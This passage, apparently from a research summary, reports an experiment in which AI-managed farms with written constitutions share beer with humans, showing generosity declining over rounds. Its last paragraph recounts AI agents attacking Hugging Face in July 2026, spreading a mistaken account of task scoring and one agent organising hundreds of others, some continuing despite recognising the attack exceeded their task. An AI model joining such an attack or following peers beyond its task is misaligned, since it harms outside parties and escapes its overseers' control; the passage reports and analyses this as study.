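| Starting constitution | Share of beer for humans | Beer for humans | All beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners not committed to giving 40% | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who are not selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
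| The same, but give less and refuse less when others are less generous | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Sharing declined in all four cases. In the last twenty rounds, populations that started with one of the first three constitutions gave humans about 6 per cent of their beer. Runs with a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, produced much the same ranking.

Strict farms do badly once they lose their majority. In a simplified version of the game, farms that give away half their beer and trade only with each other grow more slowly than selfish farms once selfish farms exceed one third of the population. The flexible constitution avoids some of this loss by relaxing its demands when generosity is scarce. Its principles last longer because farms do not always act on them, but humans receive less when farms don't.

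The experiment does not separate the effects of selection from those of revision. Managers rewrote their constitutions after seeing their own results, and Chassang did not run a version in which new farms went to existing ones at random. Some or all of the decline may therefore be due to managers replacing principles about humans with notes about seeds and growth. The differences between constitutions are better evidence that refusing to trade protects generosity, because revision worked the same way throughout, but managers may also have learned from failed trades.

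Outside the laboratory, goals may spread without anyone copying a whole agent. Chassang discusses the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reports do not suggest that the agents copied themselves in full. They exchanged methods and ideas on a message board, where later agents accepted an earlier one's mistaken account of how their task was scored. One of them then organised hundreds of others. One agent noted that the attack went beyond its task but continued because its peers were doing it, while another called the attack unethical and refused. Chassang compares this to the spread of ideas among people. In this kind of selection, a goal becomes common because agents persuade others to adopt it, whether or not it raises any user's payoff.
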